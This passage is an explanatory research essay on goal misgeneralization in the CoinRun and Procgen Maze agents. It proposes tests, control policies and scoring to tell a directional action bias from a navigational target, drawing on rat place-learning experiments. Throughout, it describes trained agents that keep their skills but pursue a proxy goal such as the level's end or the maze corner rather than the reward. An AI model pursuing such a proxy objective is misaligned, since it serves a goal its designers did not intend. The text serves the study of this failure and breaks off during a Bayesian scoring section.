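# Directional action biases and navigational targets in misgeneralizing reinforcement learning agents

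## Two trained agents and the question they raise

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns to act by trial and error, using a numerical score that measures success. In a new setting, such an agent can keep its skills and still head for the wrong place. The standard examples are two small video-game agents. One plays CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps from the left end of a level to a coin at the right end. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else in the level, the agent still gets past the saws and pits, but it often misses the coin and runs on to the right end. The other plays Maze, in which a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. In the training mazes, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. In a new maze with the cheese somewhere else, the agent still finds its way through the corridors to the top-right corner.

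The two agents' mistakes may differ in kind, although they look alike. An agent needs only a *directional bias* to run to the right past a coin. This is a tendency to take certain actions, such as "right", regardless of where any destination lies. An agent that finds its way to the corner of an unfamiliar maze seems more likely to have a *navigational target*, meaning that its actions change with the route to a particular place or object. Predicting what either agent will do in a level with a new shape requires deciding which description fits it. The training levels provide little evidence for this decision, because the favoured direction and the place at the end of it always went together in them.

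Koch, Langosco and colleagues first described both agents in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Langosco, Koch and colleagues released a revised version in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the title by which most people now know the work.

### Rewards, policies and generated levels

At each time step, a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a *reward*, a number the designer has tied to the task. Training adjusts the agent to collect more total reward. The result is a *policy*, a function from observations to probabilities over actions.

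Koch and colleagues trained their agents with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard actor-critic algorithm. The network has two outputs on top of shared layers. The *actor* is the policy, which chooses actions. The *critic* estimates how much reward will follow from the current state, and training uses this estimate to measure whether the actor's choices turned out better or worse than expected. After training, the critic's output plays no part in choosing actions, so the two outputs can disagree without this showing in the agent's behaviour, which will matter for CoinRun.

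Both games belong to Procgen, a set of 16 games for testing how agents handle levels they have not seen, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A program generates each level from a random number, a method called *procedural generation*, so the supply is practically endless. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CoinRun, measured how the number of training levels affects performance on new ones. With the better of the paper's two basic network designs, agents trained on 100 levels solved over 99 per cent of those levels but only about 67 per cent of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, they solved about 98 per cent of both. Koch and colleagues trained each of their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps.

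A new level from the same generator is unfamiliar to the agent, but it comes from the same distribution as the training levels. An *out-of-distribution* test puts the agent in situations that differ systematically from those used in training. The maze agent's success in mazes it has never seen is therefore unsurprising, since Procgen is designed to produce that kind of generalization. The test becomes out-of-distribution when the cheese is moved.

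### The two games in detail

In CoinRun, the character starts at the far left and the coin sits at the far right. Stationary saws, pacing enemies and chasms lie between them, and touching any of these is fatal. The coin is the only source of reward. In the original release, the level ends when the character takes the coin, dies or uses up 1,000 time steps, and the agent receives a 64×64-pixel colour image centred on the character. The image shows only part of the level, so the agent cannot see the end for much of the run. Koch and colleagues trained on Procgen's standard CoinRun levels and changed only the coin's position for the test, placing it at a random spot that the character could reach.

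To find out what score an agent could get in each game without seeing it, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained agents with their images masked out. In CoinRun, on the harder setting, the blind agent scored 5 out of a possible 10. Each level gives either full marks or nothing, so it finished about half of them. Their default network has no memory, so a blind agent can only repeat one fixed mixture of actions, which in CoinRun presumably leans heavily towards "right" and "jump". The score therefore suggests how far a habit of running right could get an agent in training. The full agent didn't necessarily learn the same habit, since finishing the other half of the levels takes other skills, at the very least dodging enemies. Blind agents also scored 4 out of 10 in Maze, where the task favours no direction, so some of the blind agents' points come from wandering in easy levels.

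In Maze, the program draws mazes from 3×3 to 25×25 squares. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which later analyzed the internals of one of the maze agents, describes the rest of the setup. The mouse starts at the bottom left. Procgen gives all its games the same 15 numbered actions, but in Maze only five differ in effect: up, down, left, right and staying put. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares, and a wrong turn always leads to a dead end. Smaller mazes are padded to fill the 25×25 grid, so the top-right corner of the maze has no fixed position in the image, and the agent can't be reaching it by memorizing a pixel position.

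There is more than one maze agent, and confusing them leads to errors. The main experiment used the *corner-square agent*, which trained with the cheese always in the single top-right square. The team also trained a series of 15 networks with the cheese on a random free square within the top-right 1×1, 2×2 and so on up to 15×15 squares. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the fifth of these, the *5×5-region agent*. Training gave the corner-square agent no reason to distinguish the cheese from the corner, but the cheese's position was informative for the 5×5-region agent, which would often have missed the reward if it just went to the corner and stayed there. At test time, the cheese can be anywhere in the maze for both agents.

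Neither the CoinRun agent nor the maze agents have any memory. Koch and colleagues left out the recurrent parts of the network design they borrowed, which would have carried information from one step to the next, and they fed the network one image at a time instead of a stack of recent ones. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues had designed the standard Procgen games so that agents perform nearly as well without memory. But its absence matters a lot for interpretation, because the same image always yields the same action probabilities. An agent that turns back from a dead end does so because of what is in the image at that square, not because of a plan it formed earlier in the run.

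The maze agent sees the entire maze at every step, so it could in principle work out a route to the corner each time. The CoinRun agent can't see the end of the level until it comes into view, so if it heads there earlier, it must be relying on something else. The 2018 release of CoinRun also painted the character's speed into a corner of the image, but the standard Procgen version doesn't show it. A directional bias is therefore the natural first guess for CoinRun, while a navigational target remains possible in Maze. These are only guesses about what each network could compute, and they don't establish what training produced.

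### Goal misgeneralization and failure of capability

Langosco and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an agent can fail out of distribution. In a *capability generalization failure*, the agent's skills do not transfer. Their example is CoinRun with the image contrast changed, which corrupts the agent's input. An agent that then falls into the first pit has failed in this way. In *goal misgeneralization*, the skills transfer but the agent pursues the wrong goal, as when it clears every pit but leaves the coin behind.

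The worry behind the distinction is that the two kinds of failure have different limits. On Koch and colleagues' account, an incapable agent can cause accidents and not much else, whereas a capable one with the wrong objective can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. Their 2021 version spells out the second case a little further, under the older name "objective robustness failure". (They later switched to "goal misgeneralization", a term they took from Rohin Shah and colleagues, partly to avoid confusion with badly specified rewards.) Training aims at a reward function

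$$R: S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R},$$

which assigns a number to each combination of a state, an action and the state that follows. If the agent earns little reward in a changed environment because it continues to act capably, yet appears to optimize some other function $R' \neq R$, it has undergone the failure, and $R'$ is its *behavioural objective*.

Goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, a proxy $R'$ that roughly tracks the true reward during training, and a test environment where the two diverge. CoinRun and Maze meet all three conditions almost by construction. In the standard CoinRun levels, the coin is at the far end, so the reward doesn't distinguish between reaching the coin and reaching the end. The researchers acknowledge that one could call it unreasonable to expect the agent to guess which was meant, but they reply that more realistic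 environments will also contain many such proxies.

The word "appears" is doing a good deal of work in this definition. Koch and colleagues borrow it from the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for treating a system as if it had goals: an agent has a behavioural objective if describing it as pursuing that objective helps to predict what it does. Nothing need represent the objective inside the network. (The 2022 version adds a formal definition, which compares goal-directed and other explanations of an agent's path.)

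This informal definition allows an agent's behavioural objective to be either a direction or a place. The function $R'$ takes actions as well as states, so it could give a point for every press of "right" or a point for standing at the end of the level. The definition excludes one trivial case, an objective that just rewards whatever the policy happens to do. This would rule out "reward for pressing right" for an agent that only pressed "right", since the objective would just restate its policy. But the CoinRun agent also jumps and dodges, so "it moves right" and "it goes to the end" both summarize a more complicated pattern of behaviour. One can therefore accept the definition, and accept that the agent misgeneralized, without knowing whether it was pursuing a direction or a place.

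### One label becomes two

The researchers' own account of this point changed over time. In 2021, Koch and colleagues sorted their experiments by type of failure and grouped CoinRun with the corner maze as "action space proxies", in which the agent substitutes a simple rule about actions, "move right", for the true reward. They argued that the CoinRun policy wins out in training because it is simple in terms of actions, "simply move as far right as possible", and that the same was true of the maze.

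Elsewhere, the same paper describes the CoinRun agent as having learned to "reach the far right end of the level", which is a destination. A few paragraphs later, it attributes both failures to a visual feature (coin or cheese) no longer coinciding with a positional one (right or top right). A reader could therefore think of the CoinRun agent as having a habit, a destination, or a preference for positions further to the right. The three descriptions work equally well for showing that an agent can be skilled and wrong at once.

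One reader of the project's online write-up objected to the pairing, commenting that navigating to the top-right corner feels significantly more complex than always moving right. The reader granted that a proxy only has to be simpler than the intended goal for training to favor it, but suspected that the size of the difference matters, because a smaller gap might take fewer well-chosen examples to correct. CoinRun was puzzling on this view, because its gap looked potentially large, yet agents learned to pursue the coin when only a few per cent of training levels had it moved.

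The comment is a weak argument that the maze agent has a target. What looks complex to a person may be easy to compute for a convolutional network that sees the whole maze, and neither side of the exchange had a way to measure complexity. The comment is still quite a strong objection to the label "action space proxy". Going "up and right" is not enough to get through a maze with dead ends, so an agent that does so reliably must be doing something the label leaves out.

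By 2022, Koch and colleagues had stopped giving the two agents the same label. In the revised version, they class CoinRun as a *directional* proxy and the corner maze as a *location* proxy. They also list CoinRun under location, but this refers to the critic. When they made the end wall permeable, the actor kept running through it, although the critic's value estimate had peaked just before the wall. The same trained network therefore received both labels, directional for the actor and location for the critic.

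The split seems more plausible than the single category it replaced, but the best-known observations can't justify it. Moving the coin distinguishes an agent that seeks the coin from one that heads for the far end of the level, and moving the cheese distinguishes an agent that seeks the cheese from one that heads for the corner. Neither change distinguishes heading for the far end from moving right, or heading for the corner from moving up and right with some way of getting round walls. What behavior, in what sort of level, would show which label is correct?

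## What a directional bias and a navigational target each predict

To find a level where a habit of moving right and a destination on the right predict different actions, we need to state each as a rule that gives an action in every square of every level, including levels nobody has built yet. "It moves right" doesn't specify what the agent does at a wall, and "it goes to the corner" doesn't specify what the agent does in squares where the path to the corner first leads away from it.

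### The rival rules

Let $x$ be the agent's square, $L$ the level's layout of walls and objects, and $\pi(a \mid x, L)$ the probability that the policy takes action $a$ at $x$ in $L$. Let $d_L(x, y)$ be the number of steps on the shortest open path from $x$ to $y$. This grid notation fits Maze exactly but CoinRun only roughly, since the character in CoinRun also has a speed and can be in mid-air.

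A *fixed bias* uses the same probabilities everywhere:

$$\pi(a \mid x, L) = p(a).$$

The blind agents that Cobbe and colleagues trained on masked images could do nothing else. A *conditional bias* lets the probabilities depend on the agent's immediate surroundings,

$$\pi(a \mid x, L) = p\big(a \mid n_r(x, L)\big),$$

where $n_r(x, L)$ is the part of the level within $r$ squares of the agent. "Right, but jump at an obstacle and go up if blocked" is a rule of this kind. The CoinRun agent must have at least this much, because it reacts to saws and pits. No destination appears in the formula, and $r$ is small.

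A *navigational target* brings in a destination $g$. In every square, the agent takes the action that leaves the shortest remaining route:

$$a^*(x, L) = \arg\min_a \, d_L(x_a, g),$$

where $x_a$ is the square that action $a$ leads to. It matters that $d_L$ measures distance along the corridors. An agent that reduced its straight-line distance to the top-right corner would only ever want to go up or right, which is a conditional bias again, and the first deep dead end would trap it.

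The target $g$ can be defined in three ways. A *fixed-place target* is a location defined by the layout, such as the top-right corner of the maze, regardless of what is there. An *object target* is the location of a particular object in the current level. This may not be the object the designer intended. Langosco and colleagues point out that the CoinRun agent could be heading for a tall, left-facing wall. An *open-ended target* is the reachable square furthest in one direction, so it moves when the level gets longer. An agent with the open-ended target "as far right as possible" will go left if this eventually gets it further right, which distinguishes it from an agent with a bias to the right.

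Finally, a *context-dependent mixture* combines two rules with a weight that depends on the situation:

$$\pi(a \mid x, L) = w(x, L)\,\pi_1(a \mid x, L) + \big(1 - w(x, L)\big)\,\pi_2(a \mid x, L).$$

An agent might run right until the coin comes into view and then head for it. Such mixtures are plausible, but if $w$ can take any value, a mixture can fit any run after the fact. Anyone proposing a mixture therefore has to specify in advance which rule the agent follows in which contexts.

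### Five tests

The table shows the behaviour each rule predicts on its own, for an agent that favours moving right and whose supposed destination is at the right-hand end. A mixture of rules predicts the behaviour in one column in some contexts and the behaviour in another column in others.

| Test | Fixed bias | Conditional bias | Fixed-place target | Object target | Open-ended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
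| Detour: the route first leads away from the destination | Pushes right and gets stuck | Goes right while it can, turns only when blocked | Turns away at the junction | Turns away at the junction | Turns away if this leads further right in the end |
| Overshoot: the level continues past the destination | Carries on | Carries on | Stops or returns | Stops or returns | Carries on |
| Moved start: the agent begins beyond the destination | Moves further away | Moves further away | Goes back to the place | Goes back to the object | Moves further away |
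| Moved or removed object | No change | No change | No change | Follows the object; no prediction once it is gone | No change |
| Newly blocked route, with another one open | Pushes against the block | Turns at the block, in its usual fallback direction | Takes the other route | Takes the other route | Takes the route that leads furthest right |

In a detour test, where the agent turns matters more than whether it turns. Suppose an agent runs right along a corridor, meets a wall and goes up through the only opening, which leads round to the coin. An agent steering towards the coin would make these moves, but so would one following the rule "right, and up if blocked". Because the agent turned at a square where it couldn't go right, the turn doesn't show what it would have done if right had been open.

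For a maze agent whose supposed bias is "up and right", a diagnostic junction is one where right is open but leads into a blind alley, while the route to the target corner goes left or down. An agent with a conditional bias goes right, while an agent with the corner as its target takes the route to it. If the route went up instead, an agent whose bias ranks up above right would also choose correctly. The alley should be deep, because an agent that sees the three squares around it can tell that a two-square alley is closed and pass it by without knowing where the corner is.

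An agent's behaviour after a wrong turn is informative too, especially if it has no memory. Take the rule "right if open, otherwise left". At the end of a blind alley, the agent steps back one square, finds right open again, and returns to the end, for ever. Some randomness in its actions will free it, but slowly. Suppose it tries to go right with probability $p = 0.8$ and left with probability $q = 0.2$. Let $T_k$ be the expected number of steps it needs to get from the $k$th square of an alley to the square before it. In an alley $n$ squares deep,

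$$T_n = \frac{1}{q}, \qquad T_k = \frac{1}{q} + \frac{p}{q}\,T_{k+1}.$$

In total, the agent needs an average of 135 steps to leave an alley three squares deep and 2,265 steps to leave one five squares deep. Once back at the junction, it will probably enter the alley again. An agent that regularly gets through large mazes in reasonable time therefore can't be relying on this kind of bias.

Overshooting does not settle whether an agent has a directional bias or a navigational target. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall in CoinRun permeable, the agent ran past it. This is evidence against a target at the wall, but not against an open-ended target such as "as far right as possible", which predicts the same overshoot as a bias because extending the level to the right adds a better destination. Distinguishing an open-ended target from a bias requires a detour test beyond the wall, with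 a blind alley on the right and a longer way round that begins by going left.

The overshoot test also has a weakness. Taking the coin or the cheese ends the episode, so an agent trained with the reward always at one spot never practises anything after arriving there. An agent that overshoots might have a target and carry on only because training never shaped its actions past that point. Overshooting is still evidence against the kind of target in the table, which the agent would return to or stay at.

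Moving the start separates a bias from a target only if the new start lies on the far side of the destination. In CoinRun, this requires a level with room to the right of the usual end. The top-right corner of a maze has no far side, so moving the start in a maze only changes which junctions the agent meets. Moving the start can always expose a memorized route, however. In a small gridworld, Langosco and colleagues compared a policy that had learned where the goal was with one that had only memorized the path to it. When they moved the start, the policy with the memorized path got stuck. Memorization is a weak explanation for the behavior of the CoinRun and maze agents, because they cope with levels they have never seen.

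Moving the coin or the cheese tests only whether the agent is targeting that object. An agent that ignores a moved coin could still have the wall as its target.

The last row needs some care in Maze. The mazes have no loops, so closing a corridor cuts off the destination unless the experimenter also opens a wall elsewhere. To an agent without memory, the result is simply another maze. To test the agent, the experimenter can place it in the same square of two mazes that differ only in distant walls, which change the direction of the route. The agent's action probabilities will be the same in both mazes if it has a conditional bias and different if it has a target.

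### Wall-following

A rule can also solve mazes without favouring a direction or aiming for a destination. A *wall-follower* keeps the wall on the same side, say its left, as it moves. In a maze without loops, it walks along every corridor once in each direction and returns to the start. Such a maze with $N$ open squares has $N - 1$ links between them, so the tour takes $2(N - 1)$ steps and passes through every square, including the corner and the one with the cheese.

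Recording only whether the agent ever reached the corner will count a wall-follower as a perfect corner-seeker. A wall-follower's route differs from a corner-seeker's because it explores the blind alleys on one side of the direct path before it arrives, and then walks out of the corner again. Testing a handful of diagnostic junctions isn't enough to rule out wall-following, because at some junctions the wall happens to lead in the right direction.

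The maze agents are probably not following walls, because they have no memory. A wall-follower goes up a corridor and later comes back down it, so it needs two different actions for the same square, depending on which way it is facing. At best, a network without memory could split its choice between the two directions, which would make it wander at random. The exception would be a game that draws the mouse differently depending on the direction of its last move, since the image would then carry some of the missing information. A tester should check this before ruling out wall-following. Steering towards a fixed destination $g$ doesn't require memory, because each square of a loop-free maze has exactly one next step towards $g$.

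### Place and response in rats

Experimental psychologists had much the same argument about rats in the 1940s. As Goodman (2021) describes in *Place vs. Response Learning*, Clark Hull held that an animal learns habits, in which a stimulus comes to trigger a movement, while Edward Tolman held that it learns how the parts of its surroundings relate to each other and uses this knowledge to work out its movements. Either theory can explain a rat that has learned to find food in a maze. In 1946, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish considered three explanations: the rat might have learned to follow paths with certain visible features, to turn right at the choice point, or to head for the food's location. They set aside the first because an earlier study had found that rats made poor use of cues inside a maze.

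To compare response learning with place learning, Tolman and his colleagues used a plus-shaped maze and released each rat from either the north or the south arm. For the response group, the food was always to the rat's right, so it was in the west arm after a northern start and in the east arm after a southern one. For the place group, the food stayed in the same arm, so a rat had to turn right from one start and left from the other. Training continued until a rat made ten errorless runs in a row. *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats* (Whyte, 2009) reports that every rat in the place group reached this standard, but only three of the eight in the response group did so within 72 trials. Tolman and his colleagues concluded that rats can learn both, but that heading for a place is the simpler and more primitive disposition.

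In this design, a place-group rat with food in the west arm always went west from the choice point, whichever end it started from, so it could have succeeded by learning a compass direction without knowing where the food was. Blodgett, McCutchan and Mathews raised this objection in 1949. A Procgen agent's bias corresponds to the rats' compass direction, because pressing "right" moves the agent towards the right of the screen without turning its body. The most famous experiment in favour of place learning therefore can't distinguish a directional bias from a navigational target, the two explanations at issue for CoinRun and Maze.

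Blodgett and his colleagues separated place from direction by shifting the whole maze to different positions in the room, so that a fixed place could lie west of the choice point on one trial and east of it on another. Whyte reports that rats with only the place to go by made the most errors of the seven groups, and those that could rely on a constant direction made the fewest. Skinner and colleagues got a similar result in 2003, when most of their place rats never reached 18 correct runs out of 20. But they suspected that the rats hadn't noticed the maze had moved, because the view from the two positions was so similar. When they rotated the maze between trials instead of shifting it, rats learned the place as quickly as they learned a turn or a direction. Whyte found the same contrast in a water-filled T-maze. An agent can evidently fail a test for a place target because it can't tell the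 two test situations apart, and an experimenter who overlooks this will mistake a perceptual limit for a directional bias.

Experiments in open pools complicate what counts as the same place. In the Morris water task, a rat swims to a platform hidden just under the surface. Akers, Candelaria and Hamilton report in *Preweanling Rats Solve the Morris Water Task via Directional Navigation* that adult rats prefer to navigate by direction, and that when the experimenters moved the pool across the room, 24-day-old rats did not search at the platform's old position in the room either. In a related experiment that Whyte describes, adult rats swam in the trained direction and searched at the appropriate distance from the pool wall. This behavior fits "go to a point in the pool" well and "go to a point in the room" poorly. The maze agents' corner is likewise a place relative to the maze.

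Later researchers studied when each kind of learning controls behaviour, rather than which kind is natural to rats. In 1996, Packard and McGaugh trained rats to go from a single starting arm to a single food arm, which the rats could do by learning either a turn or a place. After 28 trials, they ran a probe trial from the opposite arm. They classed a rat that repeated its usual turn as a response learner, and a rat that made the opposite turn, back to where the food had been, as a place learner. Significantly more of the untreated rats went to the place than repeated the turn, but after another 28 trials, most of the same group repeated the turn on a second, identical probe. Temporarily silencing the hippocampus, a brain region involved in spatial memory, blocked the place choices on the first probe. In 2003, Chang and Gold saw the change earlier in training. Five of their six rats chose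 the place after 20 trials, but the pattern had reversed by 40 trials and remained reversed on every later probe up to 100 trials.

The shift is not universal. In *Knockdown of zif268 in the Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum*, 12 rats took probes on days 8 and 16 of training, and the two strategies were about equally common both times. Eight of the rats switched strategies between the probes, so roughly as many must have gone from response to place as from place to response. A rat can also learn both strategies. *Place versus response learning revisited* reports that rats well trained on a radial maze had learned both strongly, as shown by rearranging the maze to test each separately. According to Goodman's review, rats rely more on the response strategy when there are few landmarks around the maze, when they are under stress and, usually, after long training.

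The rat results are good evidence that context-dependent mixtures exist, at least in animals. They also show that one probe at one stage of training supports a conclusion only about that stage. They can't settle whether neural networks drift from targets to habits as training goes on, but a tester can check this directly by testing copies of a network saved at different points in training.

### Paying for a detour

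Alex Turner, a co-author of the study by Mini and colleagues, and his collaborators have suggested a criterion that doesn't depend on any particular maze. They would put the agent out of distribution, offer it several things that were correlated with reward in training, such as a coin, and place them so that the agent has to leave its path to one to reach another. They would then vary the distances. If the agent makes a detour for the coin, and does so more often when the coin is closer, the coin must affect its choices, because an agent that doesn't value a thing will never make a detour for it.

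The price of such a detour is easy to state. For an agent at $x$ on its way to $g$, visiting an object at $o$ first costs

$$c = d_L(x, o) + d_L(o, g) - d_L(x, g)$$

extra steps. In a maze without loops, this is twice the distance from the object to the direct path. When the object lies on the path, $c = 0$, and collecting it is no evidence of anything. An experimenter can raise $c$ step by step and find the price at which the agent stops paying. This yields a graded measure, whereas simply moving the coin yields a yes or no.

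"Never" is too strong, though, because an agent with a conditional bias can bump into a wall, turn aside and reach the coin by chance. The experimenter therefore needs to know how often the agent reaches the same spot when the coin is absent. Even a real detour may have a local cause. The rule "if there is cheese within two squares, step towards it" makes an agent go slightly out of its way for cheese, but it is still a conditional bias, with cheese as one of the conditions. Meeting the criterion is therefore good evidence that an object affects the agent's choices, but not that the agent navigates to it. To show navigation, the agent has to set off for the object while it is still far away and follow the corridors even where they lead away from it. The cheese detours of the 5×5-region agent need to be checked for this behavior.

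A test that blocks the learned path can raise the same difficulty. In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained rats on an indirect path to food, then closed it and opened new paths that fanned out in different directions. Williams, in a later account of the dispute, reports that 36 per cent of the rats took the most direct path to the food, which Tolman and his colleagues saw as proof of spatial orientation. But the only light in the room was a five-watt bulb six inches behind the food box, and critics replied that the rats had simply run towards the light.

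### One policy under two descriptions

All of these tests assume that a conditional bias and a target are different things, which a sceptic can deny. The formula for the conditional bias doesn't limit $r$, the distance over which the surroundings count. If $r$ is large enough to cover the whole level, the conditions can list every square of every maze and give each the action that the target rule picks. No test of behaviour could then separate the two rules, because "bias" and "target" would be two descriptions of the same policy.

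The rat psychologists had run into this problem too. Tolman and colleagues noted that on one definition of "expectation", their theory and its rival differed only in terminology. Goodman recounts that Tolman later described both kinds of behaviour in terms of maps, in 1948. An animal with a broad map can take short cuts and find its way from a new start. An animal with a narrow "strip map" can only get from one point to another, so it is hard to distinguish from an animal with a habit.

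One reply to the sceptic is that the two descriptions differ enormously in length. A 5×5 grid has 557,568,000 possible mazes without loops. A list giving the action for each cell of each maze would have about 14 billion entries, while "take the shortest route to the top-right corner" is one line and also covers every larger maze. The agents trained on 100,000 levels, so they can't have learned such a list entry by entry. The network must compute something far more compact that produces the right entries. This reply doesn't fully settle the matter, since a description's length depends on the language used. "Shortest route" is a short phrase in English, but a convolutional network may need a lot of machinery to compute one. Still, the gap here is so wide that no reasonable choice of language seems likely to close it.

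The better reply to the sceptic is that the target rule gives a definite forecast for every new maze. A list of conditions drawn up from past runs gives no forecast for a maze that isn't on it, and a conditional bias that takes in only walls within a small distance $r$ gives a definite forecast that is often wrong at a diagnostic junction. If the target rule keeps being right, someone who prefers to speak of a bias can add another exception after each run, but only by looking up what the target rule would have predicted. The sceptic is right that there is no sharp line between the two. A network could respond to walls 3, 8 or 20 squares away, and its behaviour would become more target-like as that distance grew. But we can measure $r$ by finding how much of the maze a rule must take into account to predict the agent's next move as well as the target rule does. This requires writing down both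 rules before the agent enters the test levels, then scoring each by the probability it gave to the moves the agent actually made.

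## Choosing test levels and scoring the runs

To compare two rules, a tester needs levels where they predict different moves. Random generation produces fewer of these than one might expect. In small mazes, an agent that only moves up or right can often reach the top-right corner, so a high success rate in these mazes is weak evidence that an agent is navigating to a target.

### Why small mazes tell little

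A maze can be represented as a grid of rooms, with either an opening or a wall between each pair of neighbours. A 3×3 grid has 12 such pairs. A maze that connects all nine rooms without a loop has exactly eight openings, and there are 192 such mazes. Each has a single route from the bottom-left room to the top-right one. How many of these routes use only up and right moves?

Such a route has two moves of each kind, which can come in six orders. For each order, we fix the four openings the route uses and count the ways to attach the other four rooms without making a loop.

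The route "right, up, up, right" leaves out two rooms in the top-left corner and two in the bottom-right corner. In each pair, one room borders one room on the route and the other borders two. We can connect the two rooms to the route separately, in 1 × 2 = 2 ways, or join them to each other and connect the pair to the route through any one of three openings. That makes five ways for each pair and 5 × 5 = 25 layouts for the route. The mirror-image route, "up, right, right, up", also has 25.

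The staircase "right, up, right, up" leaves a chain of three rooms and a single corner room, which we can attach in two ways. The middle room of the chain doesn't border the route, but each end room borders it on two sides. If the middle room joins only one of its neighbours, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to complete the chain. If it joins both, any one of four openings attaches the whole chain. The chain can therefore be completed in 8 + 4 = 12 ways, which gives 2 × 12 = 24 layouts. The mirror-image staircase has another 24.

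The route along the outside, "right, right, up, up", leaves a 2×2 block. Here it is easier to use Kirchhoff's matrix-tree theorem, which turns the count into a determinant. Each diagonal entry is the number of neighbours a room has, and each −1 marks two leftover rooms that are neighbours:

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}3&-1&-1&0\\-1&4&0&-1\\-1&0&2&-1\\0&-1&-1&3\end{pmatrix}=36.$$

The other outside route also has 36, so the total is

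$$36+36+24+24+25+25=170,$$

or 89 per cent of the 192 layouts. Only 22 layouts ever require a step left or down. In a maze of 2×2 rooms, up and right moves are enough in all four layouts. In a maze of 4×4 rooms, the same method gives 72,596 layouts out of 100,352, or 72 per cent. The share falls as mazes grow, but not very fast at first.

These percentages treat all layouts as equally likely, which they aren't in Procgen. Koch and colleagues report that Maze uses Kruskal's algorithm, which opens walls in random order and skips any opening that would create a loop. *On the Minimum Spanning Tree Distribution in Grids* (Tapp, 2024) studies the resulting probabilities. Layouts in which neighbouring rooms are also close together along the corridors tend to come up more often. For example, a grid of 2×3 rooms has 15 layouts. The nine with an opening between the two middle rooms each have probability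 6/84, and the other six each have probability 5/84.

*Balanced spanning trees of the 2-by-N grid* (2025) obtains exact probabilities for small grids two rooms high by going through every order of the openings. Tapp describes a version of the probability formula that needs only the orders of the walls that stay closed. A maze of 3×3 rooms has four such walls, so there are only 24 orders to go through. By this formula, the most likely layouts each come up 0.68 per cent of the time and the rarest 0.35 per cent, compared with 0.52 per cent if all were equally likely. These differences barely change the share of mazes in which up and right moves are enough, which is 88.6 per cent for mazes generated this way and 88.5 per cent under equal weighting.

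Anyone applying these figures to Procgen needs to convert its maze sizes from squares to rooms first. Walls fill whole squares in the game's images, so a row of $n$ rooms takes up $2n-1$ squares. A maze of 3×3 squares therefore has 2×2 rooms, a maze of 3×3 rooms takes up 5×5 squares, and the largest mazes, at 25×25 squares, have 13×13 rooms. Koch and colleagues don't spell out this convention, so a tester should print the grid of one small level to confirm it. If it holds, up and right moves are enough in all of Procgen's smallest mazes.

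### Picking the levels

Success rates over random levels therefore mix a few informative mazes with many uninformative ones. A better method is to generate many mazes, work out which move each rule predicts in every square, and keep only the mazes where the route to the supposed target passes through at least two squares where the rules disagree. As before, the blind alleys at these squares should be deep.

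In Maze, the tester can also add each level's reflection across the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The reflection keeps the start and the target corner in place but swaps up with right. If an agent that favors moving up over moving right does well in one version by luck, it will tend to do badly in the other.

Large mazes have more of these disputed squares, but they are also harder, so an agent that has a target may fail in them for lack of skill. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) measured how often language model agents took an optimal step in gridworlds. Accuracy fell as the grid grew and as obstacles became denser, while distance to the goal had a significant effect only in the larger grids. A small convolutional network may well behave differently, but its lack of skill can still be mistaken for the lack of a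 target. The remedy is to include equally large mazes in which both rules predict the same route. If the agent also gets lost in those, its failures at disputed squares are weak evidence about its target.

The tester should finalize the list of levels before running the agent, choosing them by their layouts alone. Choosing levels after watching the runs makes it too easy to keep only the ones that support a favourite explanation.

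Since the CoinRun and maze agents have no memory, a tester doesn't always need a full run. Placing the mouse in a disputed square and reading the probabilities from the actor's output gives the policy's exact response to that image. Repeated visits to the same square give the same probabilities, so the sample size for a claim about how the agent treats junctions is the number of different levels, not the number of visits. Full runs are still useful for finding which squares the agent reaches by itself.

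### Control policies

A success rate of, say, 80 per cent means little until we know how simpler policies score on the same levels, so three hand-written control policies serve as a comparison.

The simplest control makes random moves in the favoured directions. In Maze, it presses "up" or "right" with equal probability and ignores the image. Pressing towards a wall does nothing, but a wrong turn into an open branch ends any chance of success, because this policy can't go back. Averaged over the 192 layouts of 3×3 rooms, it still reaches the corner 46 per cent of the time. In CoinRun, the corresponding control mostly presses "right" and "jump".

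The second control is a conditional bias, "right if open, otherwise up". It reaches the corner in 87 of the 192 layouts (45 per cent), so attending to the adjacent walls doesn't help by itself.

Beating this one hand-written rule doesn't rule out every conditional bias, so a tougher control fits the rule to the agent. The four squares next to the mouse can be open or blocked in 16 combinations. The tester can estimate the agent's action probabilities for each combination from half the levels, then use that table to predict its moves in the other half. A table is impractical for a wider view, because the 24 squares surrounding the mouse in a 5×5 window have about 17 million combinations of walls. The tester can instead train a small network to imitate the agent from a cropped image. If the imitator predicts the agent's moves at new disputed squares as well as the target rule does, the agent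 probably isn't using the distant parts of the maze.

The third control is a shortest-path follower, which is given the supposed target and takes a shortest route to it. It gives the best achievable score and confirms that the agent could finish each level in the time available. A version with added noise is a fairer comparison. The tester can set the noise so that the follower makes about as many mistakes as the agent in levels where the rules agree, then compare the two at squares where the rules disagree.

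### A worked score

Controls give a benchmark, but a run also contains evidence at each step, which a bare success or failure throws away. Bayes' rule provides a way to add it up. Multiply the prior odds of two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to each move the agent made:

$$\frac{P(\text{target}\mid \text{run})}{P(\text{bias}\mid \text{run})}=\frac{P(\text{target})}{P(\text{bias})}\prod_t \frac{P(a_t\mid \text{target})}{P(a_t\mid \text{bias})}.$$

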